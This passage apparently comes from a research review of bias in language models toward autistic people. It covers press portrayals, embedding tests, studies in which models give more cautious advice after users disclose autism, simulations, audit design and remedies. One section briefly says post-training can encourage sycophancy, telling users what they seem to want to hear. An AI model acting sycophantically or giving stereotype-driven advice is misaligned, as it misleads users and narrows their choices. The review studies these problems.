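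Post-training on human preferences also cannot explain the results in earlier sections, because BERT, Whisper and OpenAI's 2019 detector never went through it. It is a rival explanation only for chatbots and other assistants, where it could operate alongside rarity in the corpus. If rarity is the cause, a model should already predict autistic writers' sentences poorly before post-training, whereas if post-training is the cause, the model should predict them about as well as anyone else's at that stage and its output should become narrower afterwards.

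## Advice and portrayals when someone is said to be autistic

Language by autistic people is rare in training corpora, and models may misread it. Models learn what tends to go with the word "autistic" from text about autistic people, much of it written by journalists, clinicians and parents. Autistic people write some of this text too, as some of the Reddit users in AUTALIC evidently did.

When a user tells a chatbot "I'm autistic", the statement could help the model predict the user's wording, but it could also make the model's advice fit what other people have written about autism. The second effect isn't a performance gap, since it could occur even if the model interprets every word correctly.

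### Autism in British newspapers

Karaminis, Gabrielatos and colleagues (2023), in *Portrayals of autism in the British press*, collected the articles that mentioned autism in ten national newspapers from 2011 to 2020, about 24,000 documents and 19 million words. They looked for collocates, which are words that appear unusually often within five words of "autism" or "autistic". A collocate had to be statistically reliable and have a mutual information score of at least 3:

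$$\text{MI} = \log_2 \frac{\text{observed co-occurrences}}{\text{co-occurrences expected by chance}}$$

A score of 3 means the two words appear together eight times as often as expected by chance. Training a model to predict the next word rewards it for learning the same kind of regularity.

The researchers kept the 100 most frequent collocates of "autism" and of "autistic". For "autism", 38 of them concerned adversity, including "disorder", "risk", "severe" and "MMR", the vaccine falsely linked to autism. For "autistic", 34 referred to age, gender or family, and the most frequent was "son". "Sons" appeared near either word 4.6 times as often as "daughters". In general articles from the same newspapers, "son" was only 1.28 times as common as "daughter".

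The team then read roughly 100 randomly chosen passages in which a word such as "boy" or "son" appeared near one of the two terms.

| How the passage presented autism | Share of passages |
|---|---|
| As a disability or vulnerability | 34.7% |
| As a deficit or disorder | 33.7% |
| In connection with a violent act | 14.3% |
| In connection with treatment or support | 11.2% |
| As a difference | 3% |

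In 90.8% of the passages, the autistic person did not initiate the action described. Even some adults were portrayed this way, such as a man whose father told a newspaper that autism was making it hard for his son to find work. Descriptions of autism as a difference seemed to become more common over the decade, but the samples were too small to confirm this. They also covered only boys and sons, so passages about autistic women might look different.

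Training corpora include newspapers, but 19 million words is a tiny part of a modern corpus. Karaminis and colleagues did not study language models, so their results show the kind of writing about autism that a model could learn from, but not whether that writing affected any model's behaviour.

### Associations in embeddings

An embedding is the list of numbers with which a model represents a word or sentence. Brandsen, Chandrasekhar and colleagues (2024), in *Prevalence of bias against neurodivergence-related terms in artificial intelligence language models*, tested embeddings from 11 models with the Word Embedding Association Test. In its standard form, the test takes two opposed sets of words, such as $A$ for danger and $B$ for safety, and calculates how much closer a word $w$ is to the first set:

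$$s(w) = \underset{a \in A}{\text{mean}}\,\cos(w,a) - \underset{b \in B}{\text{mean}}\,\cos(w,b)$$

The score is the average of $s$ for the words of interest minus the average for a set of comparison words, divided by the standard deviation of $s$ across both sets. In an invented example, if autism-related words averaged 0.06, comparison words averaged 0.01 and the standard deviation was 0.05, the score would be $(0.06 - 0.01)/0.05 = 1$.

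The researchers found that the 11 models had, on average, generally high levels of bias against terms for autism and other neurodivergent conditions. *Artificial Intelligence in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder*, a review, reports that this bias was particularly high in tests about slurs, violence and obsessiveness. Words related to autism were even negatively associated with words for honesty, though many people consider honesty a common autistic strength. In a separate test of whole sentences, "I have autism" had stronger negative associations than "I am a bank robber".

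That comparison is weaker evidence of bias than it seems, because embeddings represent topic as well as attitude. "I have autism" reads like a medical disclosure, so it may be close to negative words because many of them concern illness. "I have epilepsy" gave a similar result. The honesty result is harder to explain this way. None of the 11 models resembles a chatbot of December 2026. Most were small models built to compare sentences, and one was GPT-2.

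An association in an embedding may not affect what a chatbot tells users. Sometimes a similar bias is obvious in a chatbot's reply, as when a model in a 2022 study responded "I'm sorry to hear that" to a user who had mentioned being an autistic dad. Bias in advice is harder to assess, because a single answer can look reasonable even if the model gives it far too often.

### Twelve stereotypes turned into questions

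Wohn, Çarık and colleagues (2026), in *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?*, measured how often language models' advice changed when a user disclosed autism. They wrote a dilemma for each of 12 documented stereotypes. For "introverted", a tired user asks whether to join colleagues for drinks. For "obsessive", the user asks whether to suggest a favourite film or try something new.

Six models (GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3 235B and DeepSeek-V3) each wrote 20 variations of every dilemma, which gave 120 scenarios per stereotype. Each model then answered every scenario ten times when it included a statement such as "I am autistic" and ten times when it didn't. For each answer, the model had to choose A or B and give a reason.

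The researchers also had to check that each scenario measured its stereotype. They ran the scenarios twice more, with the user claiming either the stereotyped trait or its opposite, such as "poor social skills" or "good social skills". If a model's advice did not change between the two, the scenario could reveal nothing about whether the model attributed that trait to autistic users. Advice changed significantly in 64 of the 72 combinations of model and stereotype. (The four versions bring the total to about 345,000 answers, so only half of them compare disclosure with non-disclosure.)

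Disclosing autism significantly changed the advice in about half of the 72 combinations. For four stereotypes, disclosure had an effect in at least five of the six models. The percentages below are averages over all six models, calculated from the published counts. The effect size φ is 0 if disclosure makes no difference to the choice and 1 if it completely determines the choice.

| Stereotype | Cautious option | Chosen without disclosure | Chosen with disclosure | φ, lowest to highest model |
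|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introverted | Decline the invitation | 35% | 74% | 0.28 to 0.59 |
| Obsessive | Stick with a favourite | 42% | 82% | 0.37 to 0.55 |
| Aromantic | Stay home instead of going on a date | 34% | 46% | 0.03 to 0.20 |
| Dangerous | Avoid a confrontation | 36% | 43% | 0.03 to 0.13 |

Claude 3.5 Haiku's advice changed most on invitations: it told users to decline 16% of the time when they did not disclose autism and 74% of the time when they did. The significance tests treated all 1,200 answers in each condition as independent, although they came from only 120 scenarios. This hardly matters for effects as large as those for invitations and favourites, but it could matter for confrontation, where two of the five significant results had p-values of 0.02 and 0.04.

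### Stereotype or general caution

The results don't support the "dangerous" label, because most of the models treated autistic users differently from users who said they were dangerous. Disclosing autism made five models less likely to recommend confronting someone. When users called themselves dangerous, violent or intimidating, three models were more likely to recommend it, one was less likely, and two did not change significantly. The check for "aromantic" is hard to interpret because the trait words included "ugly" and "loner" as well as "asexual".

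The models' advice on invitations matched the stereotype that autistic people are introverted, but the effect was surprisingly large. The models told autistic users to decline 74% of the time, compared with 55% for users who called themselves introverted, shy or something similar. If a model merely assumed that autistic people were introverted, the label should have had no more effect than the trait itself. The models also recommended sticking with a favourite more often to autistic users (82%) than to users who said they were obsessive or inflexible (69%).

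Wohn and colleagues also tested whether the scenarios in which the trait changed the advice most were those in which disclosing autism did. The average correlation for each model ranged from 0.01 to 0.33, and the researchers conclude that stereotypes alone do not explain the changes. These correlations probably understate how closely the two effects match, because each condition had only ten answers. With a true rate of 50%, that gives a standard error of 16 percentage points, and noise that large pulls a correlation towards zero.

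General caution doesn't explain all of the results either. When users disclosed that they were autistic, GPT-4o-mini was more likely to advise them to demand that a colleague stop an annoying habit (80%, versus 71% without disclosure) and to push for an unusual idea in a group project (82% versus 70%). Perhaps its advice gave more weight to what would suit the user at that moment, which would favour staying home in one dilemma and speaking up in another.

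The study did not test what happens when the user discloses an unrelated trait, such as being left-handed, or a different diagnosis. Each disclosure followed the words "I have the following attribute", which implies that the attribute is relevant. Part of the effect may therefore come from disclosing any attribute in that format. The prompts were also synthetic and required a choice between two options, whereas a real chatbot can suggest something else, such as going for half an hour.

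### When different advice does harm

The researchers told the models to write dilemmas in which the right choice depends on the person, so a higher rate of "decline" means the advice differs, not that it is wrong.

People who tell a chatbot that they are autistic usually expect this to affect the answer, and ignoring it could seem dismissive. If social events exhaust many autistic people, an adviser who knows nothing else about the user might reasonably recommend rest more often. How much more often is hard to decide and depends on what the particular user wants.

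To find out how autistic people judge the advice, Wohn interviewed 11 autistic adults in the United States. Wohn is also autistic and told them so. The participants saw charts of how often the models chose each option, then compared the models' open-ended answers with and without a disclosure of autism.

Some autistic participants found the cautious advice supportive, and one was glad not to be pushed into something that could lead to burnout. Others found it infantilising or restrictive. One said, "it's keeping you safe. It's not helping you be you". Advice against asking someone out made one participant furious, while another thought it made sense in that situation. The same person could welcome caution in one dilemma and find it patronising in the next. The researchers chose the examples and interviewed few people, so the interviews show that autistic people disagree about such advice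 but not how many hold each view.

Reading a model's reasons sometimes changed people's minds. One participant had assumed the reasoning was condescending, then found it was about the autistic person's comfort. But a considerate reason doesn't show that the advice suits the user, and a model can produce one for either option. A considerate reason also hides the pattern in the chart, because a user sees only one answer at a time.

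The argument that this advice does harm is strongest when the advice is based on a false belief or its effects build up over time. Wohn and colleagues cite research finding that autistic people are about as interested in romance as others but have fewer opportunities, so advice to skip a date could reduce those opportunities further. Suppose a user asks for advice on 50 invitations and always follows it. At the average rates in the study, that user would decline about 18 invitations without disclosing autism and about 37 after disclosing it. This could be a relief to someone close to burnout, but someone who is lonely could lose most of their chances to make friends.

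Despite their criticisms, most participants said they would disclose autism when asking for personal advice. One suggested asking the same question with and without the disclosure. Others preferred to describe the relevant trait, which gives a model a better basis for advice than the label does.

### A group project with one autistic member

Beyond the advice a model gives autistic users, its stories reveal assumptions in its output about autistic people in general, including when a teacher or colleague asks about them. *Exploring Implicit Perspectives on Autism in Large Language Models Through Multi-Agent Simulations* (Park, Beltran and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o-mini to simulate four students who had to finish a group assignment by five o'clock.

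Each student had a name, a subject, a personality and a memory of earlier events. In each of four versions, the researchers described a different student as autistic, and the other students knew it. The researchers ran each version 30 times, for 120 simulations in all. Students talked in pairs when they came near each other in a virtual town. After each conversation, GPT-4o-mini answered questions from both students' points of view.

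One question, which did not mention autism, was whether the student had had any specific difficulties with the other person. Non-autistic characters said yes 58% of the time after talking to the autistic character and 43% after talking to each other. The autistic and non-autistic characters also answered questions about the effect of the difference between them.

| Answer | Non-autistic characters, about the autistic one | Autistic characters, about a non-autistic one |
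|---|---|---|
| Treated the other differently because of it | 77% | 39% |
| Had difficulties because of it | 35% | 76% |

The explanations were also one-sided. Non-autistic characters were patient, checked on the autistic character's progress and broke down complex ideas, which according to one answer is "often necessary when communicating with someone on the autism spectrum". Autistic characters were grateful for this help and struggled or became anxious without it. In one simulation, GPT-4o-mini wrote that a messy table with papers and coffee cups might overwhelm the autistic student, but it raised no such concern about the others.

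Park and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o-mini represents autistic people as socially dependent. Clear instructions and patience can help, and many autistic people want them. The objection is that the model portrayed only the autistic student as having needs and only others as able to meet them, before the student had asked for anything. The researchers propose building the double empathy problem into models instead, so that both sides share responsibility for misunderstandings. That would replace one contested account of autism with another, though a model could avoid presuming incompetence without adopting either.

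The questions probably produced some of the asymmetry. Asking whether someone had difficulties "because" the other person was or wasn't autistic suggests that there were difficulties. The 15-point difference on the neutral question is better evidence, although the characters' descriptions still mentioned autism prominently.

The answers also contradict each other. Non-autistic characters usually said they had treated the autistic character differently, but autistic characters rated the difference in their treatment at only 2.2 out of 10. GPT-4o-mini wrote both sets of answers after the same conversations. The researchers analysed these answers, not the behaviour in the conversations, so the study shows more about how the model describes working with an autistic person than about how it would write the dialogue.

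### Possible causes and newer models

*Algorithmic Fragility and Persona Bias in LLM-Generated Autistic Communication* attributes deficit stereotypes in language models to training on clinical and outsiders' accounts of autism. The newspaper and embedding studies fit this explanation, but none of the work in this section compared models trained on different text. Post-training could also be responsible, because it can encourage sycophancy, or telling users what they seem to want to hear. For example, a model may respond to a tired user who mentions autism as if the user wanted permission to stay at home. It might have learned to associate autism with deficits from its training text, and post-training might then lead it to turn that association into protective advice.

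Newer models have replaced all six that Wohn and colleagues tested, including the one Park and colleagues used, and the leading models of December 2026 are far more capable. Greater capability might help a model identify what a particular user wants, but it might not make the model less protective. No published study appears to have repeated either experiment on current models.

The closest newer test, *How Frontier LLMs Adapt to Neurodivergence Context* (2026), uses 576 responses to examine how frontier models change their answers when their instructions describe the user as neurodivergent. It also examines whether this description stops the models from urging users to conform to non-autistic expectations, but it does not count how often they recommend the cautious option.

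Other work from 2026 suggests that the wider problem persists. In *When Machines Get It Wrong*, Garrido-Merchán and Cirera Tirschtigel (2026) conclude that language models perpetuate myths about autism more than people do, though they share their data and code only on request. In a study by Special Olympics International and Oregon State University, five popular models wrote stories about people with and without intellectual disabilities, and consistently portrayed those with intellectual disabilities as childlike, dependent and in need of supervision, according to Disability Scoop's *AI Has Ideas About Intellectual Disabilities. It’s Not Always Accurate* (2026). A model that associates disability in general with dependence could have produced much the same result in Park and colleagues' simulations, because most of the students had no disability in their descriptions and the autistic ones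 were otherwise identical to them.

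## How to test for the gap and how to narrow it

Only one experiment so far has changed a model's training text while keeping the model's design the same, and it involved people with dementia rather than autistic people. Most studies of autistic language compared small or poorly matched groups. Auditors could match groups better with existing methods, but isolating the effect of the training text would require training new models.

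### Designing an audit

An auditor first recruits autistic and non-autistic people of similar ages and gives everyone the same task on the same topic. This wasn't possible in the Polish exam study, because its two groups answered different questions. Transcribers shouldn't know who is autistic. People who type or use a speech-generating device need a way to take part, or the results will describe only fluent speakers.

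Existing posts are cheaper to collect, but the auditor has to guess which writers are autistic. Chambers and Kelley matched their forums by style of post, but some of the autism forums welcome non-autistic members, and autistic people can post in the general ones. Asking participants directly avoids this guesswork and lets the auditor record who has a formal diagnosis and who identifies as autistic without one.

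The auditor then needs to decide which answers are correct. Participants can sometimes help with this. After the map task, the person who said "we're going to go past the duck" could listen to the recording and confirm that they meant it as an instruction. The label would then record what the speaker meant, even if most listeners would have heard it differently. When the question is whether a remark is hostile, the reader's reaction matters too, so the auditor needs annotators from both groups.

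*Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (Rizvi, 2025) describes how hard it is to agree on such labels. In a study led by an autistic researcher, six annotators, four of them neurodivergent, labelled posts from Twitter and Reddit. After each round they discussed their disagreements, and the researchers revised the labels. Agreement rose from −0.3 in the first round, which is worse than chance, to 0.2 in the second, and eventually to a moderate level. The annotators at first favoured finer categories, such as separate labels for anti-autistic language and for language hostile to disabled people in general. By the end they preferred just two labels, "anti-autistic" and "not anti-autistic", which also gave the highest agreement.

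Higher agreement doesn't prove that the labels were better. The annotators saw different sentences in each round, and people who discuss their answers tend to converge. They were also less confident about calling a sentence harmless when they worked in a group, which suggests some social pressure. An auditor could collect everyone's labels privately, hold the discussion, collect them again and publish both sets. That would keep autistic annotators' views visible when the majority outvotes them.

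Autistic people should also help choose what the audit measures. A student may care much more about a false accusation of cheating than about a politeness score. Rizvi argues that affected communities need the power to change a project's design and outcome, and that asking for their views near the end is not enough. Researchers rarely ask at all. In Rizvi's review of studies of robots and autism, researchers had developed 90% of the robots without feedback from autistic users.

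Evaluations should report results separately for each group, because an overall figure can hide a gap. BERT labelled about 77% of all dialog acts correctly, but its accuracy was 73% for autistic participants. Evaluations should also report the direction of errors, since a program that overestimates politeness does different harm from one that underestimates it. The same table should include annotator agreement for each group, because less consistent labels can create an apparent gap.

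Finally, someone who doesn't know which group each speaker belongs to should read a random sample of the errors, sort them by cause and count how many fall under each. Liu and colleagues noticed that some unusual strategies appeared in several autistic participants and others in only one. With counts, they could have said which kind caused most of the errors. The remedy depends on this, because more training data from other autistic people can teach a model a shared habit but not one unique to a single person.

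### Speakers count for more than utterances

The number of utterances is a poor guide to whether a sample is large enough for comparing groups of people, because utterances by the same person resemble one another. Liu and colleagues defended their sample partly on the grounds that it had about as many utterances as other hand-labelled datasets, which is a fair argument when the aim is to train a classifier.

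Statisticians allow for this by calculating an effective sample size, the number of independent utterances that would give equally precise results. For $N$ utterances, with an average of $m$ per speaker and a within-speaker correlation of $\rho$:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

The 16 autistic participants produced 3,091 utterances, or about 193 each. Even a correlation of 0.05 between the model's results on utterances from the same speaker would shrink the effective sample to about 290, because 3,091 would be divided by 1 + 192 × 0.05 = 10.6. At an average accuracy of 75%, that correlation would mean that the model's accuracy varied between speakers with a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points.

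| Design | Utterances | Effective sample |
|---|---|---|
| 16 speakers, 193 utterances each | 3,091 | 291 |
| 16 speakers, 386 utterances each | 6,182 | 305 |
| 32 speakers, 193 utterances each | 6,182 | 583 |

Recording the same people for twice as long adds almost no information. Sixteen speakers can never provide more information than 16 ÷ 0.05, or 320, independent utterances, however long they talk.

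The true correlation in that study was probably lower than 0.05. Adding speaker intercepts to the regressions roughly doubled the standard errors, which implies a correlation of 0.01 to 0.02 and an effective sample of 700 to 1,000, still less than a third of the utterances.

The same reasoning can be used to choose the size of a new audit. Suppose the auditor records 200 utterances per person and wants an 80% chance of detecting a five-point gap, such as 78% against 73%. Each group would need roughly 30 people at a correlation of 0.02, and just over 60 at 0.05. At 0.05, cutting the recordings to 50 utterances per person would raise the number needed in each group only to about 80. An auditor with a fixed budget should therefore usually record more people for less time, and include a speaker intercept in the analysis.

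### An experiment that would isolate the cause

Even a perfect audit of a finished model can't show whether its pretraining corpus caused the gap. To find out, researchers would have to pretrain copies of one architecture on at least three different corpora of the same size, fine-tune them all on the same examples, and give them the same test.

| Corpus | Contents |
|---|---|
| Edited | Encyclopedia articles and news |
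| Casual | The same, with 5% replaced by non-autistic people's posts |
| Autistic | The same, with 5% replaced by autistic people's posts on similar subjects |

The casual corpus is a control, because autistic people's posts differ from news in many ways unrelated to autism. Without it, a benefit from informal writing could be mistaken for a benefit from autistic writing.

Researchers would compare the gap between the two groups across the models. In an invented example, the model trained on edited text scores 78% for non-autistic people and 73% for autistic people, a gap of five points. The casual model scores 80% and 76%, and the autistic model 80% and 78%. The shortage of informal text would then account for one point of the original gap, and the rarity of autistic writing for another two. The remaining two points would have some other cause, perhaps the fine-tuning examples or the labels.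 Researchers would need to repeat each training run several times, since two runs on identical text can differ by a point or more by chance.

This would be expensive at the scale of a leading model of December 2026, but researchers already train small models on limited amounts of text to study language learning. Many of these "BabyLMs" learn from 100 million words or fewer, so 5% would be at most five million words. The 33,216 Reddit posts in Chambers and Kelley's second test, at 300 words each, come to almost ten million words for the two groups combined. Enough text probably exists, though that doesn't mean anyone should use it.

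The choice of test also matters. *Are BabyLMs Deaf to Gricean Maxims?* (2025) tests whether small models notice replies that break conversational rules, such as the rule that replies be relevant, informative and polite. It builds on a set of 25 short conversations that psychologists first used in 1996 to compare autistic children with other children. That test would show whether a model had learned the majority's rules. A model that had learned from autistic people's writing might do worse on it and still understand autistic people better. The experiment would therefore need conversations whose autistic speakers had confirmed what they meant.

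A result from small models might not hold for large ones, which are better at adjusting to a writer's style from context. Running the experiment at three or four sizes would show whether the effect shrinks as models grow. If it disappeared well before the size of current models, the training text would be an unlikely cause of any gap found in those models.

### Changing what the model learns from

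The most direct remedy is continued pretraining, in which a developer resumes next-word prediction on a new collection of conversations or community writing. In the earlier invented example, a group making up 1% of the corpus uses a certain wording 30% of the time, and everyone else uses it 2% of the time. Without information about who is writing, a model gives the wording a surprisal of 5.5 bits. If continued pretraining shifted the model's predictions to match a corpus in which the group wrote 20% of the text, the probability of the wording would rise to 7.6% and its surprisal would fall to 3.7 bits. Everyone else's text would become about 0.04 bits harder to predict at each opportunity to use the wording, which is a small loss but applies to far more people.

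None of the studies of autistic language described here tried this. *Adapting Large Language Models for Character-based Augmentative and Alternative Communication* (2025) tried something close for people who type on communication aids, some of whom are autistic. The researchers trained a classifier to tell spoken from written sentences and used it to score text from C4 and film subtitles. They then fine-tuned models in stages on the scored sentences and on smaller collections closer to what users of these aids write. The best model, tiny by current standards at 350 million parameters, got better at predicting simple conversation but not at predicting prepared talks by one user of a communication aid.

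That failure is a reason not to treat "atypical" as a synonym for "conversational". Some autistic people favour formal wording, which a model might predict less well after learning to expect casual talk.

Developers could also use gentler filters when they build the corpus. The case for this comes largely from audits of dialect, none of which involved training a model on the text that the filters removed. In the calculation for the invented wording, filtering out half of a small group's text made hardly any difference, so loosening filters in general would probably achieve little and would let in more spam and abuse. It would be better to loosen rules that remove nearly all text of one kind, such as the rule against short lines, which could delete most transcripts. Researchers could easily find such rules by running autistic people's posts and transcripts through the published filters, alongside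 matched text from other people, and counting how much of each gets through.

### Giving more weight to the worst-served group

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all examples, so a small group has little influence on the result. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) instead minimises the loss of whichever group the model serves worst:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \max_{g} \; L_g(\theta)$$

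Here $\theta$ stands for the model's internal numbers and $L_g$ for its average loss on group $g$. In practice, each group has a weight $q_g$, and the training program raises the weights of groups with high loss after every step:

$$q_g \leftarrow \frac{q_g \, e^{\eta L_g}}{\sum_h q_h \, e^{\eta L_h}}$$

The constant $\eta$ controls how fast the weights change. Suppose two groups start with equal weights, the losses are 1.2 for autistic speakers and 0.8 for the others, and $\eta$ is 0.5. One step raises the autistic group's weight to 55%. If the losses stayed the same for ten steps, the weight would reach 88%. In real training the autistic group's loss should fall as its weight rises, and the weights settle when neither group's loss is clearly higher.

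The best-known tests of the method use photographs and pairs of written sentences, and none of the autism studies here used it. It would suit fine-tuning on a corpus such as Liu and colleagues', where every speaker's group is known, but it could easily fail there because a large model can nearly memorize 24 conversations. Training loss would then be close to zero for both groups, and the method would have nothing to correct, even if the model still did worse on new autistic speakers.

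Noisy labels are another danger. If annotators disagree more about autistic utterances, those utterances will have a higher loss however well the model handles them, and the method will train the model to memorise the annotators' inconsistencies. The method also treats autistic people as one group. If BERT's gap came from two or three speakers, extra weight on all 16 would mostly go to people whom the model already handled well. The developer must also know which training examples come from autistic people, and many of them would prefer not to disclose that.

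### Examples in the prompt

A developer can add examples to a model's instructions without changing the model, which takes almost no work. But when Rizvi gave four small models definitions and examples of anti-autistic language, the results on the AUTALIC sentences were mixed. Current models may make better use of them.

To understand an individual, a model may also need examples of how that person speaks rather than definitions of prejudice. For "we're going to go past the duck", a few earlier instructions from the same speaker would probably help more, because they would show how this person gives commands. A current model can process months of someone's messages before interpreting the next one, and it would not need to be told whether the person is autistic. An audit could test this by measuring accuracy with zero, five and twenty examples from the speaker.

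A short note can also explain private meanings to a model. Someone who knows Mary, the girl who cried "You got a splinter" whenever she was hurt, could tell the model what the phrase means. The model could not learn this from text by other autistic people, because the meaning is particular to Mary.

### Adapting a model to one person

Personal adaptation goes further by changing the model itself, and the clearest results come from speech recognition. Paulo Condado, a researcher in Portugal, has cerebral palsy and dysarthria, which is difficulty controlling the muscles used for speech. Most strangers can't understand him. In *DIY Customized Speech Recognition for a Person with Speech Disabilities*, Condado and Lobo (2026) fine-tuned Whisper on 765 recordings of him reading sentences, totaling 3 hours and 22 minutes. Fernando Lobo, who has no speech disability, wrote 100 new sentences for the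 test without seeing the training set.

| Whisper version | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 49.2% | 17.0% |
| Large-v3 (2023) | 30.4% | 12.4% |

The larger model's error rate fell from nearly one word in three to one in eight. Condado then built a phone app that repeats his words in a synthetic voice about two seconds after he finishes speaking. He uses it to order coffee, among other things.

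He did all this on one desktop computer with low-rank adaptation (LoRA). *Understanding Personalization Gains in Whisper ASR* (2026) gives the formula:

$$W' = W + BA$$

$W$ is one of the model's large tables of numbers and stays fixed. Training changes only $B$ and $A$, two much smaller tables whose product has the same shape as $W$. If $W$ has 1,280 rows and 1,280 columns, it holds about 1.6 million numbers. At the rank of 8 that Condado and Lobo used, $B$ and $A$ together hold about 20,000.

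LoRA is less accurate than fine-tuning the whole model. *Adapting Foundation ASR Models to Dysarthric Speech* (2026) found that its error rates were 15 to 39% higher, in relative terms, when both methods used the same recordings. With full fine-tuning, 1.4 hours of speech gave most of the benefit, cutting the error rate on read sentences from 128% to 15.8%. With 22.5 hours, it fell to 10.7%. *Choosing a PEFT Variant for Per-Patient Dysarthric ASR* (2026) also found full fine-tuning more accurate, but its LoRA file for one patient took up only 63 megabytes, while a full copy of Whisper large-v3 takes about three gigabytes at standard precision. A clinic with hundreds of patients might reasonably accept a few more errors to save that much storage.

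These gains may not all come from learning the person's voice. Condado made his recordings in one office with one webcam. In the autism assessments, fine-tuning Whisper on the adults' speech improved its transcription of the children as much as fine-tuning on the children's own speech did. Whisper transcribed Lobo's Portuguese well without adaptation, which suggests that the language was not the main obstacle, though the paper gives no error rate for him. *Understanding Personalization Gains in Whisper ASR* uses a better design, comparing an unadapted model, one adapted to a pool of speakers and one adapted to the individual on the same recordings. Only the personal model's advantage over the pooled one can count as learning about that individual.

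Dysarthria also differs from most language problems in autism because it changes how words sound. Someone other than the speakers wrote the test sentences, and none of these studies shows whether an adapted recogniser would keep an autistic speaker's invented word or reversed pronoun. The method could plausibly learn a word that appears in the training recordings, but someone who speaks only a little may never produce three hours of speech.

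Adaptation is possible for writing too. *I, Robot?* (2025) describes a language model that its lead author, who uses a communication aid, fine-tuned on his own conversations and writing so that it could complete his messages. Its instructions are to match his vocabulary and humour and not to introduce new ideas. He both built and judged the model, so the result is weak evidence of how well the approach would work for others. But the approach treats his own usage as correct, which none of the group-level remedies can do.

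### Training people instead of models

None of these remedies changes the reading habits of non-autistic people, who supply most of the labels and receive most of the messages. In *NeuroBridge*, Haroon, Toumanios and colleagues (2025) built a chat program to change those habits. The user talks with a simulated character who is direct and takes language literally. When the user writes a message, the program offers three versions of it, two of which the character could misunderstand. If the user picks "Is there a way to speed up a vision model?", the character asks whether the user wants to know if it is possible or wants specific methods. The program then explains the confusion and suggests a clearer wording. Other exchanges deal with figures of speech, emojis and replies that sound blunt.

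Most of the program ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The researchers gave it sample messages and feedback to imitate, and left the word "autism" out of its instructions to avoid bringing in the model's stereotypes. Three autistic students advised the researchers throughout, and their advice changed the design. They wanted the character to ask "Do you mean X or Y?" instead of guessing, because that was how they handled uncertainty themselves.

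Twelve non-autistic people aged 18 to 34 then used the program for a session and rated several statements from 1 to 7. On average, they gave 5.8 to the statement that it had helped them recognise differences in communication, and 6.4 to the statement that autism is a social difference others need to understand. They hadn't rated these statements beforehand, so the ratings don't show that their views changed. The researchers also didn't observe them talking to an autistic person afterwards.

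Some participants seem to have learned the wrong lesson. One thought the character's comprehension was "a bit below average", and others couldn't believe that anyone would find a simple emoji confusing. The autistic advisers had told Haroon and colleagues that similar examples can be confusing in some contexts. A few participants thought the program had malfunctioned. Participants also rated the idea that social skills training can benefit autistic people at 5.3, which fits poorly with the program's aim of shifting the burden of adapting.

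The participants mostly found the character realistic, and those who knew least about autism were especially ready to trust it. If the portrayal is wrong, they would also be the least likely to notice. Several participants suggested adding characters with different styles and links to autistic people's own accounts. With those additions, a program like this might help prepare annotators. Training does seem to affect labels. In the AUTALIC project, Rizvi found that annotators who finished soon after their orientation agreed more with one another, though there were only nine annotators.

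### Collecting data with consent

Most of these proposals need more language from autistic people than researchers now have. Collections of clinical recordings are small because each recording takes a participant, a clinician and hours of transcription, and because researchers can't simply post a person's voice and diagnosis online. Social media offers millions of posts, but from a narrower range of people. *Using Twitter to Detect Psychological Characteristics of Self-Identified Persons With Autism* (2019) points out that people who say on Twitter that they are autistic are probably younger and better educated than autistic people in general.

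People whose posts are collected have also not agreed to take part. In early 2024, researchers at the University of Hawaii published a program meant to identify autistic Twitter users. They had collected 6.5 million tweets from people who used the hashtag #ActuallyAutistic and from a comparison group. Five months later, Jaiswal, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *Addendum*, announced that they had deleted the data and the models because they had never obtained explicit consent. They feared that insurers, universities, employers or governments could use such a model to profile people, and they asked other researchers to pause similar work.

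Jaiswal, Shah and colleagues (2024) distinguish two kinds of consent in their commentary *Ethics of the Use of Social Media as Training Data*. A community can consent to a model being built at all, which researchers can find out by designing it with that community. Each person can then consent to the use of their own data. Approval from an ethics board does not guarantee either. A person might donate messages to improve a speech aid but refuse to let them train a screening tool, so a single tick-box for "research" would not be enough.

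After the request for a pause, *Diagnosing autism spectrum disorders using a double deep Q-Network framework*, published in August 2025, again tried to identify autism from Twitter posts.

Chambers and Kelley kept the Reddit posts they collected private, citing the same fear of misuse. Other researchers therefore can't check whether the detector's bias remains after adjusting for each forum unless they collect the posts again, which would create a second copy of the data the first team was trying to protect. It would be safer for the holders of a private corpus to run other researchers' analyses on it and release only the totals.

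### Does better understanding make people easier to identify?

Autistic people have a serious reason to oppose some of these remedies, because they could make autistic writers easier to identify. A model that adjusts its predictions to an autistic writer's style must in some way encode that style, and someone with access to the model could train a small classifier to extract that information.

The danger would exist without the improvement, though. The deleted Twitter models used techniques that were already old in 2024, and their best AUC for classifying users was 0.78. Detection can also work by combining many weak clues, which doesn't require understanding any of them, so keeping language models bad at autistic language would offer little protection.

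Weak detectors can also do harm. Suppose a university ran a detector with an AUC of 0.78 on 10,000 applicants, 3% of them autistic, and set the cutoff to flag 5% of the non-autistic applicants. If the scores in both groups followed bell curves of equal width, the detector would flag about 87 of the 300 autistic applicants and 485 of the others, exposing some people's disability and wrongly attributing one to many more.

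The objection is strongest against group DRO, which needs a list of who is autistic, and continued pretraining on community posts, which needs a large collection of autistic people's writing in one place. Anyone who obtained either could build a detector from it. Personal adaptation needs no group label, and Condado's recordings never left computers he controlled. The adapted file is still sensitive because it describes one person's way of speaking, but that person can delete it.

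Developers could therefore start with remedies that use a person's own examples, voluntarily provided, and collect group data only for audits, from volunteers who know its purpose. This would leave out people who can't supply examples or don't know that a system is misreading them, such as a job applicant whom a program has scored without explanation. The employer or vendor would have to find and fix the gap for them, which would require some autistic people's data.
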